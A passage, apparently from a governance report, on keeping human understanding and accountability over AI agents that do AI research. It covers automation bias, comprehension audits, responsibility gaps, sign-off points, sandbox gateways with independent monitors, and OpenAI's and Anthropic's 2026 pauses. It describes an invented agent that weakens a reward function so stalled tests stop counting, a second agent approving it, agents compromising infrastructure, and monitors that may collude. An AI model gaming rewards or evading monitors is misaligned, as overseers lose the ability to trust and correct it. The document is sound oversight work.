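Bainbridge also cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company uses a computer because the computer decides better than people do, the person who has to judge its decisions faces what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

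*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research rather than reporting an experiment, and an operator's sense of timing in steadying a chemical process may fade faster than a researcher's ability to read code. Its practical advice still applies, though. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. An AI company could likewise have researchers run some experiments without agents, although this would slow the work somewhat.

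### People who trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured two kinds of error that result. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

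In one experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events. When the monitor failed to announce six events, these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without a monitor missed 0.18. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the monitor was not. Students with the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company that looked only at total errors would correctly conclude that the monitor helped, but might not notice that people had failed to catch about half of its mistakes.

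In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, ordering participants to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no significant difference. Explaining the bias to participants beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the monitor had missed. Expert reviewers may do better than students, but a company should not assume that a second signature or a box marked "I have checked this" will make reviewers check the work.

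Accountability may work better, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the same team made some pilots accountable and not others, in *Automation Bias*, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Only those who said they felt accountable did better, and they may have been more careful to begin with. Bodkin and colleagues cite research by this team when they predict that audits will make staff check more. The prediction is plausible, but a company cannot count on it.

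The pilots also tended to remember seeing signals that had not been there. A researcher may therefore sincerely remember checking an agent's result when they did not, which is a good reason to keep records made at the time.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Automation may also keep people from developing the skills they need to supervise it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers learning Trio, a code library none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

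The group with the assistant was not significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. That gap is about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The largest difference was in debugging, the skill people most need to find mistakes in an agent's code. The group without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

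Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been more curious to begin with. Either way, someone who saw only the finished code could not have told the two approaches apart.

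Larger trials on simpler tasks found effects in the same direction. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of two such experiments, with 585 participants, those who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment did not test the effects of years of use.

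Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. In a trial with about a thousand pupils, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss.

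Fan concludes that results seem to depend on who does the thinking, though no experiment has yet assigned that at random. Fan also concludes that the evidence does not support claims about whole populations. None of these studies examined experienced AI researchers supervising agents. The studies give a company reason to check whether its own staff still understand the work, but they do not show whether they do.

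### Fewer comments per line in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of falling attention in public code projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review one another's changes. Their data cover the first quarter of 2024, before agents wrote much code, and the nine months to June 2026, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. The median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 lines of code in the second quarter of 2026, up 183% from about 6,300 in early 2024.

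In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for changes with detectable AI use and 1.82 for all others, or 36% and 46% of the earlier rate.

These numbers look worse than they are because the changes had grown. The average reviewed change had about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026, it had about 770 lines if it showed signs of AI use and 600 if it did not. Comments per reviewed change therefore fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read.

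It is also unclear how much of the decline AI caused. Comments fell almost as much on changes with no sign of AI, though some of those probably contained AI-written code too. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only when a tool left a trace. About 17% of submitted changes had such a trace by the end, so the true share involving AI is higher.

People also kept reviewing code. In June 2026, someone other than the author had reviewed 71% of the changes with detectable AI use and 79% of the others. But this comparison counts every change equally, so a project with few people and thousands of changes has a large influence. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, both rates were about 78%. Most contributors therefore seem to work on projects that review AI-assisted code about as often as other code.

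The exception is a set of 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. Their share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the proportion of their changes that anyone reviewed fell from about half to a fifth. Even here, much of the fall came from projects that had recently become active. In projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and did not establish that AI wrote their code.

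The study is good evidence that people now comment less on each line, but weak evidence that they understand less. A reviewer can comment on variable names without understanding the design, or understand the design and have nothing to add, so finding out whether people understand the work requires asking them. Frontier companies may also work quite differently from open-source projects.

### How a comprehension audit works

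In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a contribution must show, without AI help, that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues proposed the audit in October 2026 and compared it to the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. It examines what a team knows, whereas most audits examine a product or a procedure.

The auditors need roughly the same expertise as the researchers they question, and about two weeks to learn how the company works. They follow its projects and choose contributions to audit, some at random and others because they are important, unusual or show signs of inattention, such as a team tripling its output while its reviewers comment less. The auditors then study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the team. If they find good evidence that people understood the work, or the risk is low, they can stop there and write a short report explaining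 why. They must fully audit the contributions they picked at random, because skipping some would bias the sample.

The auditors finish preparing before they notify the team, then hold the meeting soon enough that nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. The team decides who attends, but the auditors can summon anyone who played a material part. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes, and the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. Participants may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the auditors are assessing what they understood when they approved it.

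No one person has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer for each important aspect. The required depth of understanding varies. The table applies the three tiers to a hypothetical dataset, D-88.

| Tier | What it covers | A question about D-88 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how the team did the work | How did the company train the model that wrote the data, and what does the filter remove? |
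| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | What happened when D-88 made up 20% of the data? |
| Limited | Processes inside the model, and root causes of its behaviour | Why would calculations make Model 7 claim to have checked a total? "Nobody knows" is acceptable |

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. One critical gap is enough for a fail. A team gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing the gaps, if they are in less important parts or if the team lost the knowledge when a colleague left.

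Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the standard with two fictional cases. In one, agents had written about 70% of a program that compares experimental models and passes the best one to other teams. People had reviewed every change, and the team leader explained the design well. The leader said, when asked, that the program excluded runs that stopped early. But a colleague found in the code that it filled in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knew whether that had happened, and the team failed. In the other case, an engineer had reported a test result despite an unexplained anomaly and could not justify discarding the first run. That team passed because the engineer knew about the anomaly, had logged it and could discuss the weakness in the analysis. The audit tests whether people understand their work, while poor scientific judgement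 is handled through recommendations and coaching.

After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution and may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap in its understanding. If the meeting does not take place in time, the auditors record "Unable to Assess" and the same restrictions apply until it is held. The team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the original meeting so that the team does not benefit from studying afterwards. Restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Failures may not count against anyone in a performance review, partly so that staff who lacked control over the work are not blamed.

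The audit has force because a team that cannot explain its work has to stop and learn it. The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose impose no such halt, so a company can watch them worsen for months without having to decide anything.

### How many audits a company needs

Auditors cannot examine every contribution, but they can detect a widespread loss of understanding from a sample. Suppose a proportion p of contributions would fail. A randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

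1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the probability that 17 audits all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075, so auditors have a just over 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, auditors need 90 audits to have a 99% chance, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. With 17 audits, they would find a failure only 58% of the time.

A clean result therefore gives only limited reassurance. After 17 passes in a row, a company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in six contributions would fail. Finding one failure gives the company reason to look harder, but does not show which other contributions would fail.

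The formula assumes that auditors choose at random and that one result does not predict the next. If they examine the same few teams repeatedly, the results will tend to agree, and 17 audits will provide less information than the formula implies. It also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% will appear to be 15%, and they will need 29 audits instead of 17. When failures are rare, auditors do better by looking where they suspect trouble, but they should report those results separately, because including them would exaggerate the company's overall failure rate.

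### Can anyone pass, and does it matter?

Nobody fully understands neural networks, but the tiers largely keep an examination feasible, because researchers can explain a data filter or an experiment without knowing why the resulting model behaves as it does. This also limits what audits can achieve, since a team could explain every step that produced D-88 and still not foresee that bare calculations would pass on a bad habit. A pass in AI research therefore cannot offer the same assurance as one in nuclear power, where regulators examine power station operators on systems with well-understood physics. In the D-88 case, an audit would help mainly by exposing that nobody knew how the company had trained Model 6-T.

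Teams may also cram for an audit. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors can expose memorised answers with follow-up questions, as in the case of the unfinished run. Some cramming would be useful because people would learn something about their own code, but it would still hide that they had approved the work without understanding it. Auditors therefore also look for decision records made at the time of approval.

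A more practical worry is that people will use AI to cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and using screen recordings. Auditors can watch people more closely in a meeting, but a team whose release depends on the result has a stronger motive to cheat than those online workers, who had little at stake.

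Auditors who depend on a company for fees or access have a reason to give its teams passing results. Bodkin and colleagues respond that a review board should supervise the auditors, and that the strongest safeguard is a law that requires audits and bars the company from choosing its auditors. Until such a law exists, a company can end audits it volunteered for.

A harder objection to answer is that AI may review AI-written work better than people do. In the permission checks on Anthropic's coding agent, automation already caught many more dangerous commands than people did. If the same holds for research, staff might prevent more harm by improving the automated reviewer than by learning an agent's code. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review but want people to understand the work too, until someone produces a strong safety case for doing without that understanding. They point out that even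 Recursive, a startup that wants to fully automate AI research, acknowledges that doing so safely is an unsolved problem.

That reply is convincing for now, because models that share training data or ancestors may miss the same faults, and people who do not understand the work cannot tell whether the reviewer has missed one. It will become less convincing if automated reviewers prove reliable at finding faults that nobody planted. Skitka's students were better off with their monitor even though it made them worse at catching its mistakes, and a company could reasonably accept the same trade-off for routine code. The case for requiring people to understand what they approve is strongest for work that could disable the checks themselves, such as changes to monitors, reward rules and the data for the next model.

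Understanding agents' work also takes more time than the audits do. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The staff figure covers mostly meetings and leaves out the time people would need to understand agents' work well enough to pass, which could be many times larger and would slow the research. Supporters of audits see that slowdown as part of the purpose, but a company in a race will see it as the main reason to refuse audits or to set the pass mark low.

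No company is known to have piloted the scheme, and the grading rules are untested. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would separately grade each team and would need to agree at least 90% of the time, and failures would not yet stop any work. If one contribution in ten would fail, 22 audits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

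Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. A company could help settle this by having the auditors also question some people who had read only an agent's summary of a contribution, without telling the auditors who they were. If those people passed as often as the team that did the work, the audit would be measuring how well people talk about research rather than whether they understand it.

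## Who answers for work an AI did, and who can stop it

Before the work starts, a company has to decide who can stop a change to a training recipe and who must explain that decision later. A person can understand the change without having the power to stop it, or have that power without being obliged to explain how they used it. The company has to settle this in advance because several people and agents will each do part of the work, and afterwards everyone can blame someone else.

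In an invented case, a company trains its models to write programs. A reward function, the rule that scores a model's answers, runs tests on each program and scores it by the share it passes. Some programs stall, and waiting for them wastes computing power. A researcher asks an agent to cut the waste by a third. The agent changes the function so that it stops any test after ten seconds and leaves it out of the score. A second agent approves the change because training is now faster and scores are higher. Over the next six weeks, one team uses the new function to train the company's next model, another uses it to choose between datasets, and a third copies it for mathematics problems. The next model writes programs that stall on difficult inputs, because stalled tests no longer lowered its score during training.

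Both agents helped to cause this fault, and so did the researcher who set the task and the team that trained the model. Causation is a question of fact, and a complete lineage record will usually show who caused a fault. Accountability is the duty to explain the fault and face the consequences. A ship's captain is accountable for a collision even if it happened while the captain was asleep. A person is to blame only if they did something wrong or failed to do something they should have done, so a captain who left a competent officer in charge may be blameless. Legal liability means that a court can make someone pay compensation or punish them. It does not always require blame, because in many countries a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

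In the invented case, the company may be liable to a customer whose payment system froze, and the researcher may be answerable because she set the task. Perhaps nobody is to blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
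2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has picked up from experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, no person has enough control to be responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.

Society must then either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which people suffer harm for which no one can justly be held responsible.

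Critics of the first premise say it demands too much control. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child will run into the road, but is still to blame for an accident because that kind of danger was foreseeable. AI researchers know that models learn to exploit loose scoring rules, so the researcher in the invented case could have expected something of that sort, even though she could not have predicted the stalling. This argument works well for familiar kinds of failure but less well for new ones.

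A company may not be able to control each action an AI agent takes, but it chooses how much control to keep. An agent that can only propose changes is as unpredictable as one that makes them, but a person can reject its proposals. A company that removes human approval to save time cannot then use its lack of control as an excuse.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could fill the gap by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then have someone to hold to account. The officer can accept answerability, and perhaps liability, but promising to take the blame for an unpreventable mistake doesn't make anyone guilty of it. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a gap can be welcome because it relieves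 people of the burden of choices in which every option does harm.

Matthias's argument therefore holds, at most, for blame. An employer can still decide who is answerable, and a legislature can decide who is liable. But a company also faces the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, no single contribution may seem serious enough to blame anyone for. In the invented case, two agents and four groups of people contributed to the fault, and each could describe its own part as reasonable.

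### Blaming the nearest person

Companies can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had no real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names such people after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. They take the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails, which protects the reputation of the system and whoever built it.

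One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. An indicator light went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. A presidential commission agreed that they had made serious mistakes, but found that poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those mistakes.

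The researcher who set the task could easily be treated the same way. Her name is on the request, and in theory she could have read the change. But suppose agents made 60 changes to reward functions that week, and each takes 45 minutes to check. Checking them all would have taken her 45 hours. If she has ten hours a week for checking, she can properly answer for about 13 changes. The company can add reviewers, slow the agents down or let them make fewer changes. If it does none of these and keeps her name on all 60, it is using her as a crumple zone.

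Accountability therefore requires a named person with knowledge, authority and time. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) defines control similarly. Somebody must be able to notice that something is badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and must stand to lose something by keeping quiet. The last condition matters because a reviewer who annoys colleagues with every refusal, and suffers nothing from a bad approval, will approve too much. McKee also proposes that companies publish how long they take to build something and how long they take to check it. In the researcher's week, the checking time would have shown at once that the arrangement could not work.

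McKee would make a named person responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. In the invented case, that would include whoever wrote the second agent's instructions, a person an investigation might easily overlook. The agent approved the change because it had been instructed to accept anything that sped up training without lowering scores. The person who wrote those instructions had more influence over the outcome than the researcher did, and should answer for every approval that results from them.

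### Owners, signatures, certificates and licences

The simplest way to assign accountability is to give each contribution a named owner, as Bodkin and colleagues' definition of the term requires. The owner of the reward function would have to explain the ten-second limit. But the owner may have tested it only on the model the company was training at the time, and may not know that three other teams have since adopted it. Ownership works here only if a team that reuses the function must either tell the owner or take ownership of its own version. Otherwise the fault comes from combining two contributions, and each owner can truthfully say that theirs worked as intended.

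The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, have a rule for AI-assisted work. Everyone who submits a change to the kernel, the core of the system, adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Under the kernel's guidance on coding assistants, AI agents must not add this line. A human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, sign for it and take full responsibility, and a separate "Assisted-by" line records which AI tool helped. Each maintainer who passes the change on adds another signature.

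Under this rule, the second agent's approval would not have been enough. A person would have had to read a short edit on the day the agent made it, when catching the mistake would have taken by far the least effort. The rule is harder to apply well when one person has to sign for many changes. The kernel takes in more than 10,000 changes in a release cycle of nine or ten weeks, but they come from around 2,000 people, so the average contributor signs for only a handful. A researcher with 60 changes a week could comply by signing them all without reading them.

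Accounting law puts the duty higher up, on a company's top executives. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have recently evaluated them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

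An AI company's chief executive who had to certify the controls over training would have a strong reason to ask whether agents could approve one another's changes to rewards, even if the executive could not be expected to know about a ten-second limit in one function. But the phrase "to their knowledge" weakens certification, because it lets executives defend themselves by claiming ignorance. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said he had not known about the fraud, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later, a judge in a civil case ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion in damages. An AI company that adopts certification should therefore record what its executives learned and when.

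In the United States, only someone with a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may operate the reactor controls at a nuclear power station or direct those who do. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, usually on a simulator, and continue training once licensed. Plants give operators the authority to shut down the reactor if they judge it unsafe, without first persuading a manager who wants to keep it running.

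A person with training and authority similar to a reactor operator's, in charge of the next model's training run, might have noticed more and more tests stalling and stopped the run, but only if someone had first put the number of stalled tests on a display. Reactor operators also study a plant that stays much the same for years, while a company may rewrite parts of its training system every week and has no settled body of knowledge on which to examine its staff. A company could still give someone the same authority to stop a run, because that requires no theory of how neural networks behave.

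These arrangements work best together because they address different failures. A person required to sign off might have caught the original edit, and an owner who heard about each reuse could have warned the other teams. Neither would help much if the company employed too few reviewers. Only an executive could correct that, and certification gives the executive a personal reason to do so.

### Choosing where a person must approve

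A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person who has the authority to refuse. Requiring one for every action would either stop the research or lead people to approve without thinking, so a company has to choose the moments when a refusal would make the most difference. Four such moments occur in developing almost any frontier model.

| Sign-off point | What the approver has to judge | What is hard to undo afterwards |
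|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Whether the data, reward rules and security are good enough | Months of computing, and faults that spread through the whole model |
| First internal use | Which systems the model may reach, and who may use it | Anything it copies, deletes or sends out of the company |
| Letting the model work on its successor | Whether it can safely influence the next model's data, rewards and tests | Faults that later models inherit |
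| Release | Whether the safeguards will withstand misuse | Harm to the public and, if the company publishes the weights, every copy |

Companies have the most practice with releasing models. Stix and colleagues recommend that a technical team and an oversight board supervise decisions about first internal use. They would limit access to the strongest models to staff who need it and who perhaps hold a security clearance. They also recommend that the company prepare a system card for selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins.

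The broadest international agreement on human approval concerns models that work on their successors. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed that people should have to give explicit approval, and take part, before an AI system makes copies of itself or upgrades itself, and they applied the same rule to an AI system that builds new systems as capable as itself or more so. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The statement did not specify who should approve or what counts as an improvement. Read strictly, it would require a person to approve even the ten-second limit, because an agent set it and it shaped the next model, but a looser reading would let one signature at the start of the project cover thousands of such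 changes.

A company can sort agents' actions by how hard they are to undo. An agent can run an experiment on a separate copy of the code without asking, since this uses only computing time. If an agent edits a shared script and software keeps the old version, a review the next day may be soon enough. A person should approve beforehand if the agent wants to delete the only copy of a model's weights or send data outside the company. Changes to the tests for the next model should also need prior approval. They are easy to reverse, but a weakened test can keep anyone from noticing that they should be.

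An action also becomes harder to undo over time. On the first day, a colleague could have removed the ten-second limit by restoring a few lines of code. Six weeks later, the company had to retrain a model, choose its datasets again and correct the training on mathematics. A company that classifies an action only once, when the agent proposes it, will miss this. It could instead have its software require human sign-off when a second team starts to depend on an agent's change, or just before the change enters a large training run.

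### A freeze that the company cannot lift

Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, combine several of these ideas in a structure for governing research that AI does largely by itself. They see no prospect of the worldwide agreement a moratorium would need, so they want people to keep control of such research if it goes ahead.

In their structure, the research AI works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and can affect anything outside it only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It carries out only the kinds of operation people have approved in advance and can halt any action. It also writes a tamper-evident record of every action, with a copy outside the company. The research AI therefore cannot propose one action and carry out another, or ignore an order to stop.

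Before a project begins, human researchers sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work proceeds at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing the training process or the evaluations for the next model, require a written case and a person's approval. A monitoring model from the same developer as the AI doing the research checks every action before it happens. Because similar models may share blind spots or collude, a second monitor from a different developer must also approve everything outside the routine tier. It also checks samples of the routine work. The second monitor reports to an outside review panel, which reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board.

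Any of the monitoring systems can freeze a run at once, but only a person on the outside panel, not a company executive, can lift the freeze. Creating a successor model or promoting one to do the research always requires human sign-off.

Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems have already done in experiments. They found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. That result is more credible than a perfect score, but it is weak evidence of how the structure would perform in practice, because the designers ran the test themselves, the structure exists only on paper, and five cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

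The ten-second limit would have fallen into one of the higher tiers because it changed how the company trained its next model. A person would have read a written case for it in advance. That person might still have missed the loophole, especially if an agent wrote the case and described the change as a way to save time.

The outside panel could also become overloaded. In August 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 650 agent decisions a day. If each block had frozen a run and taken a panel member half an hour to clear, the panel would have needed about 40 people working eight hours every day. The gateway would therefore have to refuse most suspicious actions without freezing the run, and somebody would have to decide which ones justify a freeze. An understaffed panel would soon lift freezes without much investigation. The second monitor would also expose the company's most valuable research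 to a competitor's model. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the company would have to agree to this, or the law would have to require it.

A company could adopt the rule about restarting without building the rest. Any one of several people could stop a run, but a second person, whose own project is not waiting for the results, would have to agree before it starts again. The rule is stricter for restarting because a mistaken restart may do much more damage than a mistaken stop, which usually wastes some time and money.

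### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

OpenAI provided an example last summer of how a large company stops AI work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service in which they ran code during training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Axios, chief executive Sam Altman said the breach of Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

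The pause covered only part of the research. Some work resumed under stronger controls, and between 20 July and 6 August most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, states that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Altman had said the pause would mainly affect later models.

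OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, confining Astra to more secure research environments when preliminary evidence suggested that it might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. By these figures, the other models had already been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and the total for the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.

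The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) concludes that the computing "moved rather than stopped". This is true of the August restriction, but not of the July shutdown, after which reinforcement learning fell sharply. How much this shift matters depends on why the stop was ordered. OpenAI wanted to keep a possibly dangerous model out of insecure environments, and moving chips to weaker models did not undermine that aim. But someone who orders a stop to slow progress also has to decide what happens to the spare computing power, or researchers will quickly find another use for it.

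Outsiders could verify very little of this at the time. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks"), reports that online commenters asked what evidence would show that the company had met its own safety standard. One wondered whether other companies would start citing safety when a training run was simply going badly. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI. The computing figures it published in September fit its account, but OpenAI compiled them itself.

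McKee suggests that a checkable answer to who can say no needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI gave dates and numbers, and it had used the stop. But it did not name the person who would decide when the largest run could begin, or say how much evidence that person would need.

OpenAI's rule for smaller stops is clearer. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so nobody has to prove there is a danger first. The company also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity, so an agent could continue for about an hour even if everyone met their targets. The gateway that Ginns and colleagues propose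 would act at once, but would interrupt more harmless work. OpenAI's rule also gives the duty to three teams, and each may wait for another to act unless one person on call is responsible for the final decision.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold back a model that shows signs of trouble, by choice or because they are forced to. In November, before anything had gone wrong, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For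 Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, expects the delay to have a much smaller effect. Its median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The two judgements are compatible because Amodei compares the delay with the distance between competitors, while the forecasters estimate when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic also continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it can start its run in January with better methods than it had in November. The estimate depends on an uncertain model of AI progress and does not measure the value of better security. Six weeks of security work could matter far more than the change in dates if it prevents thieves from stealing the weights.

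Anthropic also adopted a recurring delay. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the simulation, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model, but their effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures are not directly comparable with the two to three days, which refer to a single delay at an earlier level of capability.

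The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. He had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude remained once recursive self-improvement took off, which he thinks is optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland also thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

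The wait's value also depends on how people use it. In 14 days, a safety team could test whether the new model sabotages research or hides mistakes in its code before it gets access to its successor's training. If the company grants access afterward whatever the results, the wait delays the research without giving anyone a say in it. To turn the wait into a sign-off, Anthropic would have to name a person who can extend it, and let that person's refusal stand even when a competitor has just released a better model.

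## Independent checks inside and outside the company

If Anthropic named someone who could extend its 14-day wait, that person's pay, shares and promotion would still depend on a company eager to use its new model. A checker's independence depends on who chose them, who pays them, what they may see, who can redact or veto their findings, and who receives those findings. A checker can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. An academic on a university salary can criticise a risk report freely but may have seen only the published version. An employee may be able to read everything and still have to submit the findings to the manager whose project they criticise.

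Internal auditors are employees who examine their colleagues' work. In an outside document review, experts judge the company's written argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one such review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work this way can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to take the facts largely on trust.

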